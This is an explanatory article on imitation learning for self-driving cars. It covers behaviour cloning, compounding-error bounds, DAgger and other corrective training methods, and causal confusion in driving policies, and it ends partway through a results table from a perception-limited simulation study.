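# Imitation learning for self-driving cars: its limits, and how far the driving matches what people expect

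## What does it mean to teach a car to drive by copying people?

Imitation learning is a way of building self-driving car software from recordings of people driving. Engineers fit cars with cameras, log what the drivers do, and train a neural network to produce the same driving from the same images. Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a van to steer this way around 1990, and most learned driving systems that companies and universities build today still start with imitation learning. The recordings are cheap and the drivers in them are mostly competent. It is harder to say whether the resulting car drives like a person, partly because people mean several things by "like a person".

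### One network in place of a pipeline

The older design is a pipeline of separate modules. Singh (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning*, lists mapping, perception, localisation, tracking, prediction, planning and control among these modules. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing. A perception module finds the person in the camera image and draws a box around them. A prediction module estimates where the box will be over the next few seconds. A planning module, usually a set of hand-written rules, chooses a path that leaves the pedestrian room, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. When the car makes a mistake, engineers can inspect what passed between the modules and find where the error occurred.

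Dividing the driving system into separate modules has drawbacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, point out that engineers tune a detector for detection accuracy and a planner for safety and comfort, and a gain in one need not improve the other. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner cannot account for them. Hand-written planning rules also cope badly with the large number of situations that can arise on the road.

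An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one learned model that turns sensor input directly into a planned path or control commands. (A "policy" is any mapping from what an agent observes to what it does.) Because the whole model is differentiable, training can trace an error in the final path back through every layer, including those that process raw pixels, and adjust them all together. Training therefore shapes the image processing to help the driving, and engineers don't have to decide in advance which objects to detect.

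An end-to-end system need not be opaque, because it can keep intermediate outputs, as Chen and colleagues note. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained with error signals flowing through all of it but still outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. Companies disagree about how much checking is enough. Tesla and the London company Wayve have both built on end-to-end learning, and Wayve began supervised rides through Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against pure end-to-end designs because their decisions are hard to understand. Waymo therefore runs a separate validation layer that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System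 That Learns Like Humans* (2026) quotes the technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, who rates Wayve's system as the most advanced but finds it "difficult to peer into".

### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. At each moment of a drive, the car logs an observation, meaning the camera images and usually its own speed. The log also contains the positions the car occupied over the next few seconds, which form the expert trajectory that the policy has to copy. Nobody needs to label anything by hand, because this recorded trajectory serves as the right answer. The "expert" is whoever gave the demonstration, skilled or not, and in simulators it is often a program with privileged access to the true position of every object.

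The network receives the observation and outputs a path for the ego vehicle, the car that it drives. Usually the path is a short list of waypoints: future positions at fixed intervals, say every half second for the next four seconds. Some policies output steering and acceleration directly, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference in performance between the two choices. A loss function then measures how far the predicted path lies from the human's. With squared distance as the measure, it reads

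$$
L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{y}_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\right\rVert^{2},\qquad \hat{y}_i=\pi_\theta(o_i).
$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments in the training set, $i$ is the index of one of them, and $o_i$ is the observation at that moment. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. $\hat{y}_i$ is the path the policy predicts, which has $T$ waypoints, and $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th waypoint. $y_{i,t}$ is where the human's car actually was at that time. The double bars denote straight-line distance in metres. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each of which lowers $L$ a little.

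For example, a human driver slows for a pedestrian at a crossing and has travelled 6, 10 and 12 metres after one, two and three seconds. The policy predicts 6, 11 and 15 metres. The errors are 0, 1 and 3 metres, and their squares average about 3.3. Training will reduce this average by moving the prediction towards the human's path. The formula doesn't include the pedestrian, collisions or the right of way, so the policy can learn how to drive around pedestrians only from the paths that humans took around them.

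Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a general form of this objective in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, where any measure of discrepancy can replace the squared distance. Policies built on a language model often divide the path into tokens, which are discrete symbols like the word-pieces of a text. Training on tokens still teaches the policy to copy the human, because the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens of the human's path.

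### From ALVINN to diffusion planners

The first neural network to steer a road vehicle learned from computer-generated pictures of roads rather than by copying a person. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small network that took a 30-by-32-pixel video image and a coarse laser range image and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 generated pictures because collecting enough real ones looked too laborious. It drove a converted Chevy van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training the network on human driving, with live video as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at four miles per hour, the network could drive the van at up to twenty.

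The idea came back with modern hardware in 2016. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, on about 72 hours of driving. Training minimized the mean squared error between the network's steering command and the human driver's. The network received no labels for lane markings or road edges. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another.

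Behaviour cloning assumes that the observation explains the action, but this fails at a junction, where the same image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the driver wants to go. Pomerleau had already seen his 1988 network oscillate between the two branches of a fork. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) adds a route command $c_i$ to the input, so that the prediction becomes $\pi_\theta(o_i,c_i)$. In training, the command records what the expert meant to do, such as "turn right at the next intersection". In use, a passenger or a navigation system provides it. Because a network can learn to ignore an extra input, the paper also tries a design in which the command selects one of several output branches, each specialised in one manoeuvre.

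A route command determines where the car goes but leaves many smaller choices open. If half the recorded drivers wait behind a stopped van and half pull out around it, the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of their paths, which may be a path that no driver took. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) calls this mode averaging and gives it as a reason for using diffusion planners instead. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a complete path. *FeaXDrive* (2026) also recommends this process for situations with several reasonable options. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, so the planner can produce either a path that waits or one that pulls out. The other recent family is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which reads images, writes text about the scene and outputs a driving path. Yang, Wang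 and colleagues observe that both families still get their initial skill largely from imitation.

### Why copying became the default

Human driving data is plentiful. Any car with calibrated sensors and a log of its controls produces training examples during ordinary driving, as Singh points out, and the driver's recorded actions serve as free labels.

The deeper attraction of imitation is that nobody has to write down what good driving is. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets a policy try things and adjusts it according to a numerical reward. Somebody must define that reward, and the policy must be allowed to make dangerous mistakes while it learns. Chen and colleagues warn that simple rewards, such as progress plus collision avoidance, can encourage risky behaviour. They also found no end-to-end driving policy trained by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with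 imitation. A good reward would have to assign values to a late brake, a missed gap in traffic and a cyclist's unease, and weigh them against each other. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) makes the similar point that drivers rely on unspoken norms that no traffic code fully contains. Recordings of human driving contain those norms, at least in the sense that the recorded drivers were following them.

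The recordings also contain the drivers' habits. The NVIDIA team asked its drivers to stay attentive and "otherwise drive as they usually do". That instruction is sensible, but it also makes the way these drivers drive when attentive the standard the network learns to match. Copying therefore saves engineers from having to define good driving themselves.

### Two ways to test the copy

An open-loop test runs the policy on a recording of a human driving and scores each plan, most often by its distance from the path the human took. The plan has no effect on the next camera frame, which comes from the recording. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay.

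A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, usually in a simulator, so that its actions determine what it sees next. The score depends on events during the drive, such as collisions, broken traffic rules and progress towards the destination.

Running a policy on a recording is very different in practice from letting it drive, because small errors that are harmless on a recording can compound once the policy is driving.

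### Three meanings of "human-like"

In the recording of the pedestrian at the crossing, the driver slows down well before the stripes, almost stops, lets the person cross and drives on. Someone trains a policy on many such recordings and announces that it handles the crossing like a human.

Copying people may mean that the policy's waypoints lie close to the recorded positions of the human's car. The cloning loss and most open-loop scores measure this. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, credits WOSAC, a benchmark for simulated road users, with using a looser standard that compares the overall distribution of driving behaviour instead of requiring the exact path. This is a fairer test of a policy that brakes half a second later than one driver did on one day, but it still compares only motion.

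Copying people may mean that the policy responds to the same causes they do. Suppose a human driver slowed for a pedestrian at a crossing and, other things being equal, would have driven on had it been empty. A policy could slow in the same place because of the painted stripes, or because the recorded drivers tended to slow on streets of that width. Nobody could tell these causes apart from the recording. Pomerleau encountered this problem with a network trained on a dirt road that had a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Its internal units relied heavily on the ditch's position.

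The same suspicion applies to current policies. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real street images with a pedestrian near the car's route, digitally erased the pedestrian, and compared the plans that six released policies made with and without the person. AutoVLA, a VLA model, planned to cover almost exactly the distance that the human had driven. Its error against the human's path was 0.68 metres with the pedestrian present and 0.66 metres with the pedestrian erased. This result shows that a close match with the human's path is not evidence that the pedestrian affected the plan. Because the test is open-loop and uses edited images, it cannot establish that AutoVLA would hit anybody.

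Or the announcement may mean that the passenger, the pedestrian or a rater watching a video approves of the driving and finds the slowing early enough, smooth enough and justified. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* leans toward this meaning when it lists sensitivity, flexibility and social awareness among the marks of human-like driving and argues that such a car is easier for other road users to predict. People can approve of driving that doesn't match the recorded driver's or doesn't have the same causes. A policy that notices the pedestrian and stops a car's length earlier than the recorded driver did will score worse on path error, but the pedestrian may well prefer it. In the erased-pedestrian test, the diffusion planner DiffusionDrive planned only about half the human's distance, so it seldom reached the pedestrian's position, whether or not the pedestrian was in the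 image. A passenger might call that careful driving, but most of the apparent care came from the planner's tendency to plan short distances.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Some drivers see a pedestrian, slow just enough to miss them, and pass close behind them. A car that faithfully copied such a driver, taking the same path for the same reason, would frighten the pedestrian just as much.

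## Why does a policy that copies well on recordings go wrong when it drives?

A policy can predict human paths closely on recordings and still drive badly, because its own driving takes the car into situations that the recorded human never faced. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's driving produces is called covariate shift.

### A small error, an unfamiliar view, a larger error

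Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the policy lets it point one degree too far to the right. This error would barely affect the score on a recording, but on the road it moves the car 17 centimetres sideways every second, so after three seconds the car is half a metre off its line. The camera now shows the lane from a position that attentive drivers rarely occupy, so the training set has few examples of this view or of how to get back from it. The next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, which moves the car further off its line and makes the next view even less like the training data, a process called compounding error.

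*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at junctions, using simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving logs and render a new camera view wherever the car goes. When a model called garage planned from positions on the human's drive, the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on only 2–3% of frames inside a junction. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, this rose to 12%.

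A small change in heading could make the car fail a turn. The researchers tested three models on turns they normally complete, but rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. When the rotation was towards the side on which a model was vulnerable, it failed between a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car five centimetres sideways made only one of 176 runs fail. Models fail less often on straight roads, because most of them steer back when they drift there. In one simulator, four of the models completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns.

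A policy can drift in speed as well as in direction. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that in closed loop, the driving model that ships with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, plans slower and slower driving until the car has nearly stopped.

Further training to copy human drives can make a model drive worse, even as it copies them more closely. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) gave a released model called TransFuser this further training. The model's average distance from the human's path over three seconds fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 26.5% to 12.8%. The same training improved a second model, VaVAM, on both measures.

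### How much damage a small error rate can do

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the cost of compounding errors. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it, the limit is

$$
J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon .
$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. For example, the cost might be 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. The expert is $\pi^{*}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation drawn from the expert's drives, which is roughly what a test on recordings measures.

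If a drive has $T=100$ decisions and the policy's mistake rate is $\varepsilon=0.001$ per decision, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $100\times 0.001=0.1$. In the worst case, one mistake puts the car in a situation the policy cannot handle, and it incurs the full cost at every remaining decision, up to 100 in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $0.1\times 100=10$. (An exact count gives about 5, because a mistake halfway through affects only the 50 remaining decisions.) If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the expected extra cost would be only 0.1.

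Ross and his co-authors proved a better guarantee for a policy that does well in the situations it reaches itself:

$$
J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}} .
$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is how often the policy disagrees with the expert in those situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, then $u=1$ and the same numbers give $1\times100\times0.001=0.1$. If a wrong action sends the car off a bridge, the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Comparing 10 with 0.1 assumes that both policies have the same error rate, but a rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the policy's own situations than in the expert's, and usually requires an expert who corrects the policy interactively.

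The quadratic bound is a worst case. In some problems the cost does grow with $T^2$, but the bound doesn't account for how easily a car can recover, and it becomes uninformative over long drives. A policy that acts 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 1,440 over that minute, which is more than the policy could incur by getting every decision wrong.

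### When errors grow more slowly, and when they grow faster

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found conditions under which behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic penalty. They look at the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at any point in a whole drive. In the example above this chance was at most 0.1, but it can be much smaller for the same $\varepsilon$. If the policy disagreed at every decision in one drive out of a thousand and never in the others, $\varepsilon$ would still be 0.001, but the chance of any disagreement in a drive would also be only 0.001, and the extra cost would be at most 0.1.

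Their theorem limits this whole-drive chance directly. For a policy $\hat\pi$ trained on $n$ recorded drives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\le 8\,T\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},
$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. $T$ now appears only once. The theorem has several conditions:

- Training must use the logarithmic loss, which is high when the policy gives a low probability to the expert's action.
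- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation.
- The expert's own policy must be among the candidates.
- For growth in proportion to $T$, the policy must also share its weights across time steps, as nearly all neural-network policies do.

These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell calculated how much harm a given error rate could do, whereas Foster and colleagues started from the number of demonstrations and showed that training with a suitable loss keeps whole drives free of disagreement. However, human drivers often fall outside the favourable case, because some wait behind a stopped van and others pull out in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that when experts vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of $T$.

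Steering adds another difficulty because a steering angle is a continuous number. A learned policy almost never reproduces the expert's angle exactly, so if every difference counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bounds above are useless. The size of the difference matters instead. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some such systems the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grows by 5% per decision is about 130 times as large after 100 decisions.

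The exponential result holds even for systems in which disturbances die out on their own and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections stabilize that system but destabilize the other. A learner that copies the demonstrations well will therefore amplify small errors in at least one system. In a simulation of such a system, policies that did nothing or issued random commands eventually outperformed all the learned ones.

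The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the situation and output one action at a time, with at most some fixed noise added. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies accumulated less error than plain cloning, and even less when they carried out four or eight actions between observations. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help because they include situations slightly off the expert's usual course.

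Exponential growth in errors is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, as a car does, and found that longer tasks did not increase the loss. None of these theorems determines how fast a particular car's errors will grow, so engineers have to measure that growth by letting the policy drive.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

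Ross and his co-authors proposed an interactive remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning. The trained policy then drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the policy reached. Engineers add these answers to the original data, retrain the policy on the combined data, and repeat. After several rounds, the training set contains the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

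Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with extra laps by the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which used one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

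Repeated labelling requires an expert who can give the correct action in every situation the policy reaches. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$. In a real car, it would also mean letting the policy make its mistakes in traffic. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated expert labelling as impractical for driving because it is expensive, unsafe or impossible during the drive.

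Recent versions of DAgger therefore use a simulator and replace the human with a program. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to openpilot's model, which was built for lane-keeping, not sharp turns, and retrained only 5% of its parameters. In the training simulator, the share of turns it completed rose from 19% to 51% after further training on driving logs, and to 76% after the closed-loop stage. In two simulators not used for training, the share rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without labels for situations the policy itself had driven into, completion rates were 9 to 15 percentage points lower, so those labels account for only part of the improvement. The recorded human drives completed 88–100% of the same turns.

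*RoG-DAgger* (2026) improves a policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but its method depends on CARLA and can't be applied directly to real-world data. Its check of whether the expert could still rescue a situation also assumes that other road users won't react over the next few moments.

Using a program as the expert also changes what the policy imitates. The teacher in *OPTED* learned by trial and error from maps and object positions, without camera images, so some of what a policy copies from it is not human driving.

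### Adding mistakes to the demonstrations

Engineers can alter the recordings to avoid repeatedly questioning an expert. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018, *ChauffeurNet*) did this at Waymo after finding that 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, were not enough for pure imitation. Their cloned policy handled stop signs, red lights and lane-following in simulation, but it sometimes hit a car parked at the side of a narrow street or stayed stopped behind it permanently.

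Bansal and colleagues took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and back to the original path. This gave the policy examples of a car returning to its path after leaving it. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers kept these and added penalties to the training loss for overlapping another object or leaving the road. They also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to give the penalties more influence.

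Bansal and colleagues compared the versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. The cloned policy never recovered when it started off-centre before a bend. Training with altered paths alone let the car recover in the half of the runs with lower starting speeds, and the full method recovered in all 20. In the parked-car situation, the full method collided in 10% of runs and the other versions in about half. Yet the cloned policy had a smaller error than the full method on ordinary recordings. The full method later drove a real car, though they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

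ChauffeurNet's method relies on an input that is easy to alter, a drawing of the scene from above where moving the car means moving a box. Camera images are harder to change, although the NVIDIA team had already trained its 2016 steering network on artificially shifted and rotated views. ChauffeurNet's penalties also mean engineers again have to define bad driving.

Engineers may also train a policy to correct mistakes that it doesn't make when driving. Gao and colleagues gave their DAgger-trained policy extra data in which the car began off its line at a turn and drove back to it. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 deviations that the researchers introduced, while a policy trained equally long without the new data recovered from 14. Yet it completed no more turns when it drove by itself in any of the three simulators. The errors it made in its own driving were evidently different from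 the artificial ones it had learned to correct.

### Using the policy's own drives as demonstrations

RoaD (Rollouts as Demonstrations) gets its training examples from the policy's own driving, guided by a human recording. The policy drives through a simulated copy of the recorded scene. At each step it proposes 64 paths, and the simulator carries out the one closest to the human's path. If even that path is more than three metres away on average, the method gradually blends it into the human's path. Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains the policy on the resulting drives, without hand labels or a reward.

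RoaD builds on a method for simulated traffic called CAT-K. *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) used CAT-K in a planning task to reduce collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%. CAT-K needs a fixed set of actions and exact knowledge of how the car will respond to them, and camera-based policies usually have neither.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues started with a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving and tested it in 920 scenes it had not encountered. RoaD, which trains the policy further on its own simulated drives while guiding them towards the human's path, raised the average distance between incidents from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometres and cut the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 5.3% to 2.4%. Further cloning on real drives lowered the distance slightly, to 0.42 kilometres. Cloning on human drives re-rendered in the same simulator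 raised it to 0.50, so familiarity with the simulator's graphics explains only a small part of RoaD's gain. Without the guidance, RoaD reached only 0.48 kilometres, because a policy learns little from its own drives unless something makes them better than its usual driving.

These gains required reconstructions of 8,251 real scenes. Three 20-second drives in each scene come to about 138 hours of rendered driving, which is far less than the original 20,000 hours but expensive to produce. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. RoaD also needs a policy that is already fairly good, and it assumes that the human's path is still a sensible target after the car has deviated a little, which may not be true if the car reaches a crossing two seconds later than the human did.

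Da Col and colleagues, who include some of the RoaD researchers, make the related criticism that RoaD keeps steering the car back to the recorded drive, so the policy gets little practice in the places it would reach if left to drift. They compared their own version of RoaD with DAgger-style labels from their trained teacher. TransFuser's closed-loop score was 32.9% with RoaD and 41.8% with the teacher's labels. But with the teacher's labels it also caused collisions in more scenes (23.4%, against 17.1% with RoaD) and strayed further from the human's path (1.67 metres on average, against 0.75).

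### How far better demonstrations can go

Broader demonstrations may prevent some of these failures without any correction afterwards. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small policy with 1.36 million parameters by behaviour cloning alone, widening the demonstrations in three stages. Kieto reports that the first stage, about seven minutes of manual driving, produced a policy that followed the road in one town, although roughly one run in ten ended in a collision. The second stage used broader recordings, and in the third a program collected drives systematically.

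That program went through every starting point on two town maps and worked out which turns were possible at the next junction. It placed the car up to 25 centimetres from the lane's centre and up to three degrees off its heading. It then let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds and kept the recording only if the car had made a manoeuvre that was still needed. The final training set held 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours in all.

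The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, on training routes and on others, making 72,000 decisions an hour. It also drove in a town absent from its training data. It sometimes left the road and steered back, recovering from deviations much larger than those at the start of the recordings. Kieto suggests that the policy may have learned this from the autopilot's corrections after each slightly misplaced start, but did not test this. If this explanation is right, it fits the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that spread-out demonstrations limit compounding error.

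On recordings, the released policy still copied turns less accurately than straight driving. A 30-second drive consists mostly of approaching and leaving a junction, so 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, and the policy's error was nearly twice as large in right turns as on straight road.

Kieto did not train policies on different amounts of coverage under otherwise equal conditions, so the study can't separate the effect of coverage from that of the other changes. Kieto watched the long drives but did not log them as a benchmark. The policy also received information that a camera-only car would lack, a list of points along the lane ahead taken from the simulator's exact map. Some of these points were even visible in the camera images. The roads were empty, with no pedestrians, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights while it recorded the demonstrations, so the policy never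 had to learn to brake for lights or people.

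## Does the policy brake because it sees the pedestrian?

A recording of a driver braking for a pedestrian doesn't label the pedestrian as the reason. Behaviour cloning uses any input that helps predict the braking, so a policy may learn to respond to something that accompanies the braking instead of to its cause. Researchers call this causal confusion.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two imaginary networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

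A test on recordings misses this fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car logs ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking, before the light appears, and on the first frame after the driver lets go, when the light still shows. It is right on the other 598 of the 600 frames in each minute, or 99.7%. But when the policy drives, the light can't come on until the policy brakes, so a policy that follows this rule never brakes.

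Cloning learns how often the expert brakes when the light happens to be on. A policy that is going to drive needs to know how often the expert would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, which statisticians write with the operator $do$. In the example,

$$
p(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})=\tfrac{29}{30}\approx 97\%,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=\tfrac{30}{600}=5\%.
$$

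Switching on the light doesn't affect the expert, so the second figure is the share of time the expert spends braking anyway. Introducing a real cause, such as a pedestrian in the road, would make the expert brake.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that could see the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations and scored fewer points when it played.

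In an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it. But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without the path. Results varied widely between runs.

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the causes by experiment. With $n$ candidate inputs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to act using any of these sets, ran it with different ones, and kept the set that scored best. In two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method works best when the inputs already correspond to separate features of the scene, which camera pixels do not, and they validated it only in simple settings.

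### A stopped car that stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) was a second study that found causal confusion in simulated traffic. The researchers trained policies on demonstrations by a program in the CARLA simulator. The policies received a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. They needed the speed because a single image doesn't show it.

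The policy could also use the car's speed as a shortcut. If the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the log records ten frames a second, only the last of the 300 frames shows the expert pulling away. A policy that learns to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped is therefore right almost every time, but once it has stopped, it may never start again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem, and counted a case whenever a run failed after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds with no throttle applied.

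The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of runs that failed because of inertia grew with the amount of data. The policy trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. Extra hours added common situations faster than they added variety.

To weaken the shortcut, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushed its image-processing layers to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful runs rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

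The study also compared two policies with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Both were compatible with the demonstrations, but one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

### The problem after 2019

These experiments used small networks, and designers have tried many fixes. As early as 2018, Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past motion in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples so that the network had to use other cues. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its own previous action.

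Newer planners can still perform well by relying on the car's own motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that policies can drive competitively when their only inputs are the car's own state and navigation information, and calls shortcut learning an open challenge. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the usual path-error scores change little when researchers remove a planner's view of the road. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a test, built from Waymo recordings, that keeps the first second of motion but changes the destination. A planner that merely continues its past motion will go straight on when the new goal requires a turn.

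Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call the problem a "standing hazard" but cite a paper that attributes it to covariate shift caused by feedback rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, since the brake-light rule fails only because the policy's own driving produces situations the expert avoided, such as a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. DAgger would help on either account, because the expert would label those frames "brake" and so remove the link between braking and the light. In de Haan's experiments, this took hundreds of labels for one control task and tens of thousands for another.

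Guo and colleagues also proved that in one robotics setting no amount of ordinary data helps. They add a small correcting module to a fixed model and train it on the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. If the module also receives the model's action, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. They therefore withhold the model's action from the module, much like masking the dashboard.

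### When the driver knows something the policy cannot

Sometimes the policy's input doesn't include the cause of the driver's action. A driver may brake because of a honk, but a car without microphones records the braking and not the honk. The imitation gap is the loss in performance that arises when the expert acts on information the learner doesn't have.

With enough data, cloning learns the average of what the expert did in all the situations that look the same to the learner:

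$$
\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid o)\,\pi^{*}(a\mid s).
$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, $o$ is what the learner observes, and $P(s\mid o)$ is how often the situation is $s$ in demonstrations where the learner observes $o$. The expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi^{*}(a\mid s)$. Suppose the expert can see behind parked vans, and a child is about to step out from behind one van in a hundred. The expert brakes for that van and passes the other 99 at full speed. The learner can't tell the vans apart, so it learns to brake for any van with probability 1%. A driver who can't see behind the vans should slow down for all of them, but no demonstration shows this.

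Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, first showed the effect in a maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight there. The learner could see only nearby squares, so it needed to search, which the expert never did. Cloning the expert produced a poor policy, but it produced a good one when the expert and learner had the same view.

The researchers then restricted what a simulated car could perceive in scenarios from Waymo's recordings of human driving. The policy received the positions of road lines and vehicles instead of images. In some versions it could perceive only things within six or four metres, or within a four-metre cone. In others, the researchers added errors to the car's position or hid other vehicles at random. They compared pure cloning with cloning plus a small penalty for colliding or leaving the road while driving in the simulator.

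| What the policy perceived | Collisions, cloning only | Collisions, with penalty | Off-road, cloning only | Off-road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 4-metre cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

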